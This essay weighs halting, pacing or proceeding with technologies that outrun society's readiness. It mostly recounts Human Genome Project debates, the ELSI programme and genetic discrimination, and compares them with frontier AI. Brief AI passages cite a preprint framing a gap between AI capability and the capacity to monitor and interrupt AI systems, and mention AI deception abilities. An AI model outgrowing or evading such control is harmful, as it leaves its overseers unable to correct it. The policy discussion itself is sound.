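# Halt, pace or proceed: how fast to develop a technology that society is not ready for, from the Human Genome Project to advanced AI

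## What are the three options when a technology outruns society's readiness?

Some technologies arrive before the laws, institutions and safeguards people need to live with them. Governments, companies and scientists who foresee this can halt the technology, pace it, or proceed and prepare in parallel. The United States chose the third option in 1990, when it launched the Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all human DNA. Companies and governments are now arguing over which option to choose for advanced AI.

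Halting a technology means stopping its development or deployment, either for good or until a stated condition holds. Pacing it means letting it advance only as fast as safeguards and institutions can keep up. Proceeding and preparing in parallel means developing it at full speed while working on its social problems. Much of the argument is about preparation time, the time between foreseeing a capability and having to live with its effects.

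### Genome sequencing and frontier AI

Sequencing a genome means finding the order of the chemical letters, or bases, along an organism's DNA. The human genome has about three billion pairs of bases, far more than any machine of the 1990s could read at once, so the project's laboratories worked in pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Human Genome Project* explains that they first mapped fragments of DNA to known places on the chromosomes. They then broke each fragment into smaller bits, copied the bits in bacteria, read them with automated machines, and used computers to reassemble the sequence from the overlaps. Afterward they worked carefully to fill gaps and correct mistakes. The project ended in April 2003 with a reference sequence that still had gaps. Its leaders had also set money aside to study its ethical, legal and social implications, which was new. Finding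 out what a given gene does takes further research. An insurer can't use the reference sequence to turn away people with a risky gene, because that requires a test result from each person.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers train these models on huge amounts of data, using a great deal of computing power, rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into research and engineering, which includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. AI systems now do part of this work. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Recursive self-improvement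 is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, society has less time to prepare. Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. He published a sequel in November, which Diario TI covered in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026). In it, he distinguishes AI that assists development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human participation. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so these are a company's statements about its own products and industry.

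### Distinctions inside the three options

People who say "slow it down" may mean the research or the deployment. With the genome, a government could have let laboratories read every chromosome and restricted only what insurers and employers did with test results. But an AI company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, so a rule that delays only public release would not restrict recursive self-improvement.

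Research is often the easier of the two to stop. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, that funders can attach conditions to grants and that researchers in a risky field tend to form a small network whose members know each other. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to pause the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms, assessed the risks, and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. This advantage may not carry over to frontier AI, where companies fund much of the research themselves and do it for profit.

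Society can narrow the gap by slowing the technology or by speeding up its own preparation, but only slowing the technology postpones its benefits. A policy of proceeding in parallel relies entirely on faster preparation. In Amodei's September essay, he wrote that investing in risk prevention no longer seemed enough to him, and that he now also wanted to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up.

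A halt can be a permanent ban or a moratorium. A moratorium can end on a set date, whether or not anyone has finished preparing, or when a condition is met. If it depends on a condition, somebody has to judge when that condition is met, which gives them a good deal of power over how long the halt lasts.

Pacing differs from halting in that the field as a whole keeps moving, even if one project stops for some weeks. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

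### What "ready" can mean

Halting a technology until society is ready, or pacing it so that society can keep up, requires some idea of what readiness is. Readiness can mean that laws are in force, such as a statute that forbids insurers to use genetic tests. It can mean that technical safeguards work, for instance that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack and evaluators outside the company have confirmed this. It can also mean that the people affected are able to adapt, so that doctors can interpret a genetic test and workers can find another job. Some people mean public consent. Amodei hints at this when he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down.

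These kinds of readiness develop at different speeds. A legislature might pass a bill years before any agency has the staff to enforce it. Engineers might make a product safe that the public still does not want. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. That criticism concerns legal readiness, and it would apply even if the technical safeguards were finished tomorrow. So "halt until ready" could mean a short halt or a very long one, depending on which kind of readiness its advocate has in mind.

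Measurement is a further difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in the preprint *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for what AI systems can do that matters in the world, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them, G, widens. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as the preprint concedes, so the formula is shorthand and cannot be used to calculate a safe level. Existing safeguards may have enough margin to tolerate a widening gap for a while, but a constant gap may already be unsafe. A policy that only matches the two speeds would keep G at its current size, even if that is too large.

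### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of why preparation tends to come late. He argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires people to know that it has, or will have, harmful effects and to be able to change it. In a technology's early years, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its social consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow", as quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

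His example was the car. In 1908 designers could have changed it easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Those effects are now obvious, but the car is very hard to change. Croy, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), states this as a formal dilemma. Trying to control a technology by predicting its consequences fails because early predictions are unreliable, and reacting to the consequences as they unfold fails because the technology has by then become hard to change.

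The rigidity has several sources. Collingridge stressed entrenchment, in which other technologies grow up around the first one, so changing it means changing many others too. Parson adds that people and firms come to have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge also listed competition as an obstacle, because firms or nations that race to perfect one design stop exploring alternatives.

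If the dilemma were a strict law, nobody could ever control a technology, and Parson thinks the record since 1980 refutes that. Regulators have done fairly well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways, such as through exhaust gases, because a new engine does not involve new chemistry. Croy similarly objects that foresight comes in degrees. In 1990, people could not have predicted everything about the electric car, but they could have predicted far more than people in 1908 could about the car.

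This seems right, and the genome is an example. Early in the project, critics already worried that insurers and employers would discriminate on the basis of genes. AI looks less favourable. Parson places it among the diffuse, hard-to-define technologies whose risks depend heavily on how people later choose to use them, and he considers these among the hardest to manage.

Even in this weaker form, the dilemma complicates all three options. A halt is easiest to impose early, but that is when its supporters can say least about the harm they fear or what would count as having dealt with it. A halt may also prevent them from gaining the experience they need to find out. Pacing requires a list of safeguards to wait for, and an early list is partly guesswork. A later list will be better, but by then the technology's users and makers have more reason to resist waiting. Those who proceed and prepare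 in parallel keep learning as the technology spreads, but the technology may become too entrenched for anyone to act on what they learn.

Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. This means choosing small units over large ones, keeping fixed costs low, and pursuing several designs at once. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people cannot tell how much of it is worth paying for early on, when Collingridge wants them to invest in it. If prediction were really impossible, there would be no reason to prefer the flexible design to any other. Croy more modestly advises keeping at least some correctable designs among those under development, which requires less foresight.

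### An illustrative schedule

An example with invented numbers shows how the options compare. Suppose a technology will arrive in year 4 if nobody slows it, and its safeguards will take 7 years from today. A year is "unprotected" if people use the technology without the safeguards.

| Option | In use from | Unprotected years | Years of benefits forgone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proceed and prepare in parallel | Year 4 | 3 | 0 |
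| Slow the technology by two years | Year 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Halt until the safeguards are ready | Year 7 | 0 | 3 |

If extra money and staff cut the work on safeguards from 7 years to 5, proceeding at full speed leaves 1 unprotected year, the same as the two-year slowdown, without anyone forgoing benefits. This is the strongest argument for preparing in parallel, but it depends on whether extra resources can shorten the work that much.

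Delays in the safeguards have the opposite effect. If they take 9 years, proceeding now leaves 5 unprotected years, the two-year slowdown leaves 3, and a halt with a fixed end in year 7 leaves 2. A halt that lasts until the safeguards work leaves none but forgoes 5 years of benefits. Which row of the table is best depends on how much harm an unprotected year does and how much good a year of use brings. Formal models of the best speed weigh these against each other.

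All of this assumes that people can design the safeguards before the technology is in use, which Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to doubt. Suppose instead that people can do the first four years of work in advance, but the last three require the technology to be in use, because only use reveals what goes wrong. Proceeding still leaves three unprotected years. The two-year slowdown now also leaves three, from year 6 to year 9, so it gives up two years of benefits and adds no protection. A halt "until ready" never ends, because the last three years of work can't begin while the technology is halted.

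Amodei's question about the 2023 calls to pause AI was "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He thought that studying them to solve the problems those abilities would bring was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are strong enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two would be well spent.

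The argument is good for research on how to keep AI systems under control, but even there, a halt blocks the research needed to end it only if the halt covers every kind of use. A halt on public release that lets researchers test the technology in closed conditions could still end if they learn enough from the tests. The argument is weaker for the other kinds of readiness. Legislators did not need a more capable model in 2023 to start drafting a reporting law or hiring inspectors.

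## Who wanted the Human Genome Project stopped, slowed or hurried, and why?

From the first proposals in 1985 to the mid-1990s, people had two separate arguments about how fast the Human Genome Project should go. Biologists disagreed about whether reading three billion base pairs was worth the cost, and whether laboratories should start at once or wait for better maps and machines. Ethicists, social critics and a few members of Congress worried about what insurers, employers and doctors would do with genetic information.

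Hardly anyone seems to have compared halting, pacing and proceeding and then chosen one. George Annas, a professor of health law, and Sherman Elias came closest. They wrote that perhaps the most important social policy issue was "should the Human Genome Project proceed at this time?" But they left that question unranked in their list of research priorities for the project, because they thought the project should not pay for an independent judgement of its own worth. *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (Juengst 1996) quotes them and suggests that this may be right. Eric Juengst, a philosopher, ran the project's ethics branch at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1990 to 1994, so he was defending his own programme.

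### The biologists' argument about cost and order

Most biologists first heard of the idea in March 1986, when Renato Dulbecco, a Nobel laureate, argued in the journal *Science* that sequencing the human genome would speed up cancer research. That June, a session at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York turned into a fight over it. Robert Cook-Deegan, a policy analyst who wrote a congressional report on the project and later joined its ethics working group, describes the session in *Early Skirmishes*, a chapter of his history *The Gene Wars* (1994).

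Walter Gilbert, another Nobel laureate, was in the greatest hurry. He pointed out that DNA was being sequenced at only two million base pairs a year, and that at that rate the human genome would take over a thousand years. He thought it could take about a century without any special effort. A dedicated programme of 30,000 person-years, on the scale of the Space Shuttle, would be far quicker and would cost about $3 billion, at a dollar per base pair.

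That figure alarmed the younger scientists in the room, who depended on small grants. David Botstein, a geneticist, won applause for warning against a project that would "indenture all of us, especially the young people". He joked that if Lewis and Clark had mapped the American West a millimetre at a time, they would still be somewhere in North Dakota. Botstein was willing to accept the goal, but he wanted biologists to keep their freedom to decide which work mattered.

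Robert Weinberg of the Whitehead Institute, a biomedical research centre, objected to the project's goal itself. He expected geneticists to wade "through a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information, since only a small part of human DNA had a known function. In *The Case Against Gene Sequencing*, he predicted that biologists would soon overcome the technical problems, and he complained that the decision to go ahead already looked like "a fait accompli".

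A large group took a position between Gilbert's and Weinberg's and wanted to map the genome before sequencing it. A genetic map records where recognisable markers lie along the chromosomes. If the sick members of a family share a marker that their healthy relatives lack, a disease gene probably lies near it. Maps were cheaper than sequence and useful straight away. The council of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology recommended mapping, and declared that a massive sequencing effort "cannot be adequately justified at the present time". Leroy Hood, who was developing automated sequencing, also called large-scale sequencing premature and wanted to spend the early years on better machines.

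The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, convened a committee in December 1986 to assess the proposed project. The committee's chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written an editorial against big science in biology. The members included sceptics such as Botstein and enthusiasts such as Gilbert and James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA. Gilbert soon resigned because he planned to start a company to sequence the genome. Cook-Deegan thinks Gilbert's departure made agreement easier, because his assertiveness had provoked a backlash.

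The committee considered how fast to go by comparing annual budgets. Botstein's group worked out three, of $50 million, $100 million and $200 million, and estimated that the smallest would finish the job in 2025 and the largest in 2000. Counting from 1988, the slow version would have cost about $1.9 billion in total and the fast one $2.4 billion, so finishing 25 years sooner would have cost roughly half a billion dollars more. Watson complained that people always pick the middle option to seem reasonable, and proposed adding a fourth of $500 million. The committee then settled on about $200 million a year for fifteen years, a level that Botstein had called the "crash program".

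In its February 1988 report, the committee advised mapping first and sequencing later. It kept the complete sequence as the ultimate goal, but wanted pilot projects and better technology before anyone attempted sequencing at full scale. Gilbert considered this a step backward. Many sceptics came round because the new plan would produce something useful even if the full sequence proved disappointing.

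"Slow" in this argument meant waiting until sequencing was cheap, not pacing the technology to match its safeguards. This kind of delay did little for people worried about genetic discrimination, and may even have made their problem more urgent. The committee put mapping first, and researchers use maps to find disease genes. Once they have found a gene, or even a marker close to it, they can test people for it, so the socially sensitive part of the work came early in the schedule.

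### The social argument for delay

Worries about the project's social effects were public by 1988, when the National Research Council and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment each published a major study of it. The Office's study was subtitled "Genome Projects: How Big? How Fast?" Juengst notes that both studies had sections forecasting the ethical and social effects. The main concerns were that companies would commercialise genetic science, institutions would use test results to exclude people, and patients would be pressured over whether to take tests and what to do about the results.

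Testing was the pressing issue because it would arrive long before treatment. The Scientist's *Genome Project Spawns New Research On Ethics* draws on *Dangerous Diagnostics*, a book by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin and Laurence Tancredi, to describe the problem of how to stop insurers, employers and governments from discriminating against people whom a test has labelled genetically flawed. A patient with a curable disease can be glad of the diagnosis, but someone who learns at 25 that they will develop an incurable disease at 45 gains some ability to plan and may lose their insurance.

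Some critics opposed the project more broadly. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Who's Afraid of the Human Genome Project?* (1995), cites the biologist Richard Lewontin, Ruth Hubbard and Elijah Wald among the detractors who called it wasteful, misguided and "pregnant with possibilities for social harm". Anyone who believes all three charges has good reason to want the project stopped, but the charges are not themselves a demand for a halt. Nor is Annas's complaint in 1989 that the project "has been overhyped and oversold", which Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, lists among the criticisms. He drew from it a duty to explore the dangers rigorously and in public, which a country can do while the research continues.

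Politicians were more willing to talk about timing. Cook-Deegan gives several examples in *A New Social Contract*, another chapter of his history. In 1986 a physician who advised Senator Orrin Hatch worried that genome research would lead to more prenatal diagnosis and abortion. He wanted explicit attention to ethics and thought the human genetics programme would be in jeopardy without it. In June 1988 Senator Barbara Mikulski told Cook-Deegan she feared that "go-go" science would race far ahead of prudent policies and that its effects would then be hard to contain. Although she was worried about pace, she wanted a public process to anticipate the social effects and did not ask for laboratories to slow down.

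Congressman David Obey went further, telling Watson at budget hearings in 1990 that genome research might best be delayed until the prospects for protecting genetic information were better. This was the clearest call for a conditional halt by anyone with influence over the project's funding. But Obey settled for language in a committee report that required the project to devise policy options against the misuse of genetic tests. He accepted that research and preparation would proceed together, and demanded more preparation.

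Other legislators had little patience with critics. Mervis's *On Capitol Hill* describes a Senate hearing on July 11, early in the project's life, that was supposed to be routine. Officials from NIH and the Department of Energy, which shared the project, were to tell "a very sympathetic audience" how well they were working together and what technology might result. The hearing turned explosive when a prominent senator attacked a witness who was critical of the programme. This is only one hearing, and Obey's questions suggest that Congress had not closed its mind, but the attack suggests that scientists who opposed the project in public could expect hostility.

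Nancy Wexler, a psychologist whose mother had died of Huntington's disease, chaired the project's ethics working group and opposed any delay. She thought that the danger came from existing policies and prejudices, and that people needed genetic information soon to make better choices.

A halt in one country would also have had limited effect. Eubios' *Whose Genome Project?* considers whether a nation that did not want its DNA sequenced could stop the work, and calls the question impossible. Any two people's sequences are about 99 percent the same, so a laboratory abroad could publish nearly all of the objectors' DNA sequence without a sample from any of them.

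Doctors did slow the use of one test, which identified carriers of cystic fibrosis. Researchers found the gene for the disease in 1989. People with one faulty copy are healthy carriers, but a child of two carriers has a one-in-four chance of having the disease. The available test detected only about 70 percent of carriers, so it would identify both members of a carrier couple only about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). In November 1989 the American Society of Human Genetics endorsed testing for people with an affected close relative, but advised against screening the whole population until the test became far more sensitive. An NIH workshop agreed the following March and added that the medical system needed to be much better prepared.

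This was pacing, applied only to the use of the test while research on the gene continued. The society was partly trying to protect doctors from malpractice suits and to restrain private laboratories that stood to profit from mass testing. It could only advise, and screening programmes went ahead in Britain, Canada and Denmark.

### Watson's money for ethics

Watson took charge of the NIH part of the project in October 1988. When a reporter at a press conference asked him about its social effects, he announced that he would set aside a share of the budget to study them. Cook-Deegan writes that Watson decided this without consulting anyone else at NIH. The share began at 3 percent and rose to 5 percent, and the Department of Energy later contributed 3 percent of its own genome funds. This became the ELSI programme, named after the ethical, legal and social implications it studied. The programme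 outlasted the sequencing, and *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) recounts how it grew into an international field.

Watson argued for proceeding and preparing in parallel. He thought the project was "completely correct" to pursue maps and sequence as fast as possible, but that its leaders had to be candid about how people could abuse the results and suggest laws against such abuse. He wanted to spend research money on these problems because they had arisen "independent of the genome program" but people would connect them with it anyway.

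He was right that the problems already existed. In May 1983, specialists at a workshop on Huntington's disease expected to wait another five or ten years for a genetic marker, but James Gusella's group found one about three months later. Families at risk could soon take a predictive test for a disease that nobody could treat, and questions about counselling and confidentiality that experts had discussed in the abstract suddenly needed answers. This happened years before the genome project, so cancelling the project in 1988 would not have taken the test away or protected anyone who had used it.

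But Watson's reason does not cover the increase in such tests that the project was going to bring. Juengst considers the argument that many more tests would change the nature of the problem, and finds that nobody had explained it well enough for anyone to check. The argument seems simple enough for some kinds of preparation, such as genetic counselling. Counsellors were already overstretched, and a health service that can counsel a thousand families properly may fail badly with a hundred thousand. Numbers matter less for a law against discrimination, which takes about as long to pass whether it protects few people or many.

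Watson's announcement pleased neither side. A senior NIH official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". When Watson replied that the cat was already out of the bag, the official asked, "Why put the cat on TV?" Opponents of the project suspected that the money was a smokescreen, or an attempt to buy off the people most likely to make trouble. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, announced that it would not seek the money, to keep its views independent.

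In her paper on the ethics programme in the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995), Kathi Hanna records the view that the ethics money was at best an "unavoidable political tax" that a shrewd Watson paid to reach his scientific goals. She also mentions the aim of preventing premature and overzealous regulation. Juengst partly agrees, writing that at its crassest the policy was enlightened self-interest, because geneticists can work more freely in a society that protects people from genetic discrimination. A self-interested motive is no evidence that the programme was useless, and a scientist who wanted to avoid heavy regulation had an incentive to make lighter protections work.

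But the arrangement did affect the argument about speed. The programme assumed that genome research was worth doing, so it funded studies of how to proceed responsibly, not whether to proceed. People who wanted delay also lost one of their better arguments, that nobody was preparing.

Juengst replies that scholars with grants could still turn against the project, and that its annual budget made it vulnerable if they did. Congress had steadily cut off funds for a network of genetic services in the 1970s after the network's mass screening programmes attracted bad publicity. He also points to a proposed sequel that would have collected DNA from five hundred isolated indigenous populations. NIH and the Department of Energy declined to back it while its ethical problems remained unsolved. This is decent evidence that ethical objections can hold up a project that has not started, but it is harder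 to stop one that already employs hundreds of people and has supporters in the Senate.

For Watson's colleagues, preparing seems to have meant aiming to have policy proposals ready about ten years before the sequence. In *Self-Critical Federal Science?* Juengst gives the project fifteen years from October 1990, and his earlier progress report, *Human genome research and the public interest* (1994), gives the goal of defining policy options and programmes by 1995. Nobody at NIH could promise that a legislature would enact the proposals.

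### Kitcher's argument, and whether it favours waiting

Kitcher gave the most careful philosophical defence of going ahead, first in his 1995 paper and then in his book *The Lives to Come* (1996). His argument is roughly as follows.

1. The project is scientifically valuable, although its name is misleading, since it also covers maps and the genomes of other organisms.
2. Its short-term dangers come from what institutions would do with genetic information, such as refusing insurance or offering tests without counselling.
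3. The remedies for these dangers are fairly obvious.
4. What stands in the way of the remedies is practical politics.

He treated the long-term questions separately, above all which lives parents should choose to bring into the world, and considered them much harder.

Insurance is Kitcher's best example of an obvious remedy. *Ethical Dilemmas*, Ronald Green's 1996 review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the argument. Kitcher asks readers to imagine that tomorrow, in a "great unveiling", everyone will learn their genetic risks, and about 10 percent will find they have a high risk of some disease. Today, before anyone knows, they vote on whether health insurance premiums should depend on risk. Kitcher expects people to vote no, so that the lucky help to support the unlucky.

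Some invented figures show why. Suppose that medical care costs $2,000 a year for nine people in ten and $20,000 for the tenth.

| | Premiums based on risk | The same premium for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine people in ten pay | $2,000 | $3,800 |
| One person in ten pays | $20,000 | $3,800 |
| Average premium | $3,800 | $3,800 |

Before she learns which group she is in, a voter expects to pay $3,800 on average under either system. Equal premiums therefore cost her no more on average, and they remove a one-in-ten chance of a bill she might be unable to pay, so most people would choose them. In real life, people who are already ill, or whose parents died young, have a fair idea of which group they belong to. But most healthy people in 1996 did not know, and Green thinks genetic testing was a rare case in which a society could actually hold something like this imaginary vote.

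The third step, that the remedies are obvious, is weaker in other areas. In employment, Kitcher himself allowed some genetic discrimination, for example against workers whose symptoms could appear suddenly and endanger others, as long as the employer provided counselling, retraining and another job. He changed his mind about privacy. In NOVA's *Ethics of Manipulating Genes*, an interview some years after the book, he recalled thinking that it did not matter who saw a person's genetic information if the law stopped them from using it against that person, but he had since come to want limits on access as well. With cystic fibrosis, the first obstacle was scientific. Researchers had not expected the gene to carry so many different mutations, and no law could have made the test more sensitive. The list of remedies was therefore good but incomplete, as one would expect if foresight comes in degrees.

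The fourth step bears on speed because, if the remedies are known and only political agreement is missing, a delay would teach little. It would give legislators more time, which they might not use. An insurance task force set up by the ELSI programme recommended a health system in which everyone had basic cover at a price unaffected by their genes. The Clinton administration put the recommendations into its 1993 health reform bill, which failed. If Congress had made the project wait for that remedy, it would still have been waiting in 1996, with no sign of when it could proceed.

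The same failure is also the best reason for waiting. A remedy is little comfort to people whose government refuses to enact it. Kitcher argued that the moral problems were straightforward, but he was describing what a sensible society would do, and the tests were coming to the United States as it was. Oregon did pass a genetic privacy law in 1995, based largely on a model bill drafted with support from the ELSI programme, according to *Dangerous Intersections*, another article in Issues in Science and Technology. But this left the problem unsolved in the other states and in the insurance system.

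Kitcher wanted the research to continue, but he made general access a condition for introducing genetic tests into medical practice. Dupré (1996), in *On the Necessity of Practising a Benign, or Utopian, Genetics*, agrees with the condition but doubts that anyone would meet it, because many Americans still lacked routine prenatal care and childhood immunisations. If Dupré is right, applying the condition strictly would have kept many tests out of American clinics indefinitely.

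Judging sequencing and testing separately still seems better than giving a single answer for the whole project. Researchers needed the reference sequence to develop treatments, and people could lose their insurance only because of a test result. Kitcher's argument therefore supports letting the sequencing proceed, but not selling tests before the protections are law. Holding back tests has a drawback, because some people want to know their risks and can use the knowledge, for instance when deciding whether to have children. It's also difficult to enforce when private laboratories want to sell the tests.

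The thought experiment gives a further reason to legislate before testing spreads. Equal premiums appeal to most people only while they don't know their own risk. Once tests are common, nine in ten voters in the example know they would save $1,800 a year if premiums depended on risk, and the majority in favor of sharing the cost may disappear. Testing spreads gradually, so a legislature would have years to act, but its task would become harder as more people learned that their risk was low.

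Kitcher and Dupré both hoped instead that genetic testing would eventually push the United States into sharing the costs of illness. By the time of the NOVA interview, Kitcher was more worried than when he wrote the book. He said that protections people had called necessary a decade earlier were still missing and that the country was "hideously unprepared" for the spread of genetic testing. He predicted that within twenty years everybody would know someone whose life a genetic test had changed for the worse, and that Americans might then see the need for protections.

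## Did preparing in parallel work for the Human Genome Project?

The protections that Kitcher complained were missing were still missing when the sequencing ended in April 2003. Congress passed the main one, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, in 2008, five years later and about eighteen years after the ethics programme began. If preparing in parallel means having the laws ready when the technology is, the project failed. But few people seem to have lost a job or health insurance over a genetic test in the meantime, and it isn't obvious that the programme was the reason.

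### How the ELSI programme worked

The programme's official mission was to address the project's social implications "at the same time that the basic scientific issues are being studied". The quotation is from the *ERPEG Report*, which an advisory group wrote for the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project.

NIH's share for ethics reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy had set nothing aside until Senator Al Gore told one of its officials, at a hearing in 1989, that the money would signal whether to take the department seriously. In 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum for NIH. By the end of fiscal year 1999 the two agencies had spent about $76 million on the programme, according to figures in Dolan and colleagues. That is about 3.6 percent of the $2.1 billion that the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget*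 lists for the whole American project from 1990 to 1999.

Most of this money paid for academic research. NIH published a list of topics, scholars proposed studies, and panels of ethicists, lawyers, genetic counsellors and others scored the proposals. One grant of about $518,000 paid for a study of what a complete genome map would mean for insurance, and another of about $261,000 for work on theological questions. The grantees mostly wrote articles and books.

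A working group, initially of seven members, was responsible for turning the research into policy. Wexler, the chair, sat on the project's advisory committee, and the other six were temporary consultants whom the project's director could dismiss at any time. They could hold workshops, set up task forces and make recommendations, but they could not delay an experiment or issue a regulation. An earlier ethics commission, created in 1974 to protect human research subjects, had more leverage because Congress required the health secretary to carry out its recommendations or explain why not.

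At a 1991 hearing, Congressman Bob Wise asked NIH director Bernadine Healy what would happen if an ELSI paper contained a good idea for a law. She said it would go to the health department's leadership and then, if appropriate, through the budget office to the White House. As far as she knew, the administration had not yet endorsed any such proposal.

### Four verdicts on the programme

In *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program of the National Center*, subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?", Hanna (1995) reprints that exchange. She thought the programme supported academic research well, but objected that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who did.

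The cystic fibrosis test was the working group's first major case. After a workshop in September 1990, the group pushed for pilot studies of carrier screening, and eight institutions received $1 million in late 1991 to begin work the following year. By early 1993 the test could detect 90 to 95 percent of carriers, up from about 70 percent, so it would identify both members of a carrier couple 81 to 90 percent of the time instead of about half. Much of the argument over screening had died down before the pilot studies could produce results. Hanna expected the studies to help counsellors but to contribute little to the policy debate. She credited them with setting a useful precedent by measuring the psychological effects of a test as well as its accuracy. The National Cancer Institute soon did something similar.

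The group moved faster on employment. In 1991 it asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act at work, to change its rules so that the Act would cover discrimination based on a person's genes, medical examinations after a job offer would assess only fitness for the job, and employees would have genetic privacy. The commission adopted none of these changes. In 1995, however, it issued guidance that the Act protects people whose employer treats them as disabled because of a genetic test.

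The group also did little on whether researchers could patent genes, which was already a problem, because its members assumed that other staff were dealing with commercial questions. Hanna calls the patent question the project's first policy consequence. It brought Watson into open conflict with Healy and contributed to Watson's resignation in 1992.

Relations inside the programme then broke down. Lori Andrews, a law professor who had chaired the group since 1995, resigned in February 1996 after Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. She accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and positions. Collins replied that the group needed some limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Andrews later reported hearing Watson say he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen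 out with the project's leaders, and Watson liked to shock, so the reported remark is weak evidence of what he intended in 1988.

Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. It delivered a unanimous report on December 16, 1996, according to Human Genome News' *ELSI Report Now on HGMIS Web Site* (1996). The committee agreed with much of Hanna's diagnosis. NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* describes the group's responsibilities as "much too broad to be satisfied by any single body". The committee also doubted that agencies charged with mapping and sequencing DNA should make policy on health insurance or medical records. It wanted the research grants to stay inside the genome project, close to the science, and policy to move to a new committee in the health secretary's office.

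The working group had coordinated policy options for the project, but its remaining members resigned, and by 1997 it no longer existed. The sequencing sped up shortly afterward. In June 1998 the secretary chartered an advisory committee, which covered only genetic testing.

Clayton (2001), in *Through the Lens of the Sequence*, was far more favourable. She argued that Watson's set-aside had changed what biomedical scientists expected of themselves. Scientists who had once questioned the need to study what their research meant for people now asked why nobody was doing it. Almost every week someone called for screening for a newly found gene, and the usual response was to urge caution and ask for more research. Clayton admitted that one could only speculate about the reasons, but she included the history of eugenics and the fear of discrimination. A federal research grant also helped to fund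 her essay.

Looking back in 2022, Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to several laws and to better consent forms, data-sharing rules and screening guidelines. They do not think ELSI programmes should have to show a direct effect on policy. But they conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, and that funders should say clearly who is responsible for getting research findings to policymakers. Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI funds, so the criticism is stronger evidence than the praise.

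These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because Clayton was judging scientific culture and Hanna was judging the programme's route into law. Hanna's judgement still held in 2005, when the programme's own advisers were telling NHGRI that it could not effectively present policy recommendations to Congress. The programme did meet its first official goals, as NHGRI pointed out in its own review, but the policy goal was only to develop initial "options".

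### How the schedule shrank

By the spring of 1998 the public project was halfway through its fifteen years but had decoded only about 3 percent of human DNA, according to CBS News. On May 9, Craig Venter, his research institute TIGR, and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a new company, later named Celera, that planned to substantially complete the sequence in three years (*Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company*, 1998).

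Venter planned to skip the mapping step. His laboratory would break the whole genome into small pieces at once, read them all, and use computers to work out their order. This "shotgun" method had worked on bacteria, but human DNA contains many repeated stretches that are hard to place. Human Genome News' *Private-Sector Sequencing Planned* (1998) put the cost at $300 million. The company would release its data every three months and seek intellectual-property protection for 100 to 300 regions.

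Scientists on the public project insisted that this was no real challenge to theirs. Within months they were planning their own "working draft" for the end of 2001, which The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* noted was roughly Celera's deadline. They also moved the deadline for the finished sequence from 2005 to the end of 2003. *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) called this "highly ambitious, even audacious", since only about 6 percent of the sequence was complete. The following year the project moved the draft's deadline up again, to the spring of 2000. In about ten months, the expected wait for a usable sequence had fallen from seven years to little more than one.

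| | Plan before May 1998 | Plan of autumn 1998 | Plan of 1999 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working draft | None | End of 2001 | Spring 2000 | June 2000 |
| Finished sequence | 2005 | End of 2003 | 2003 at the latest | April 2003 |

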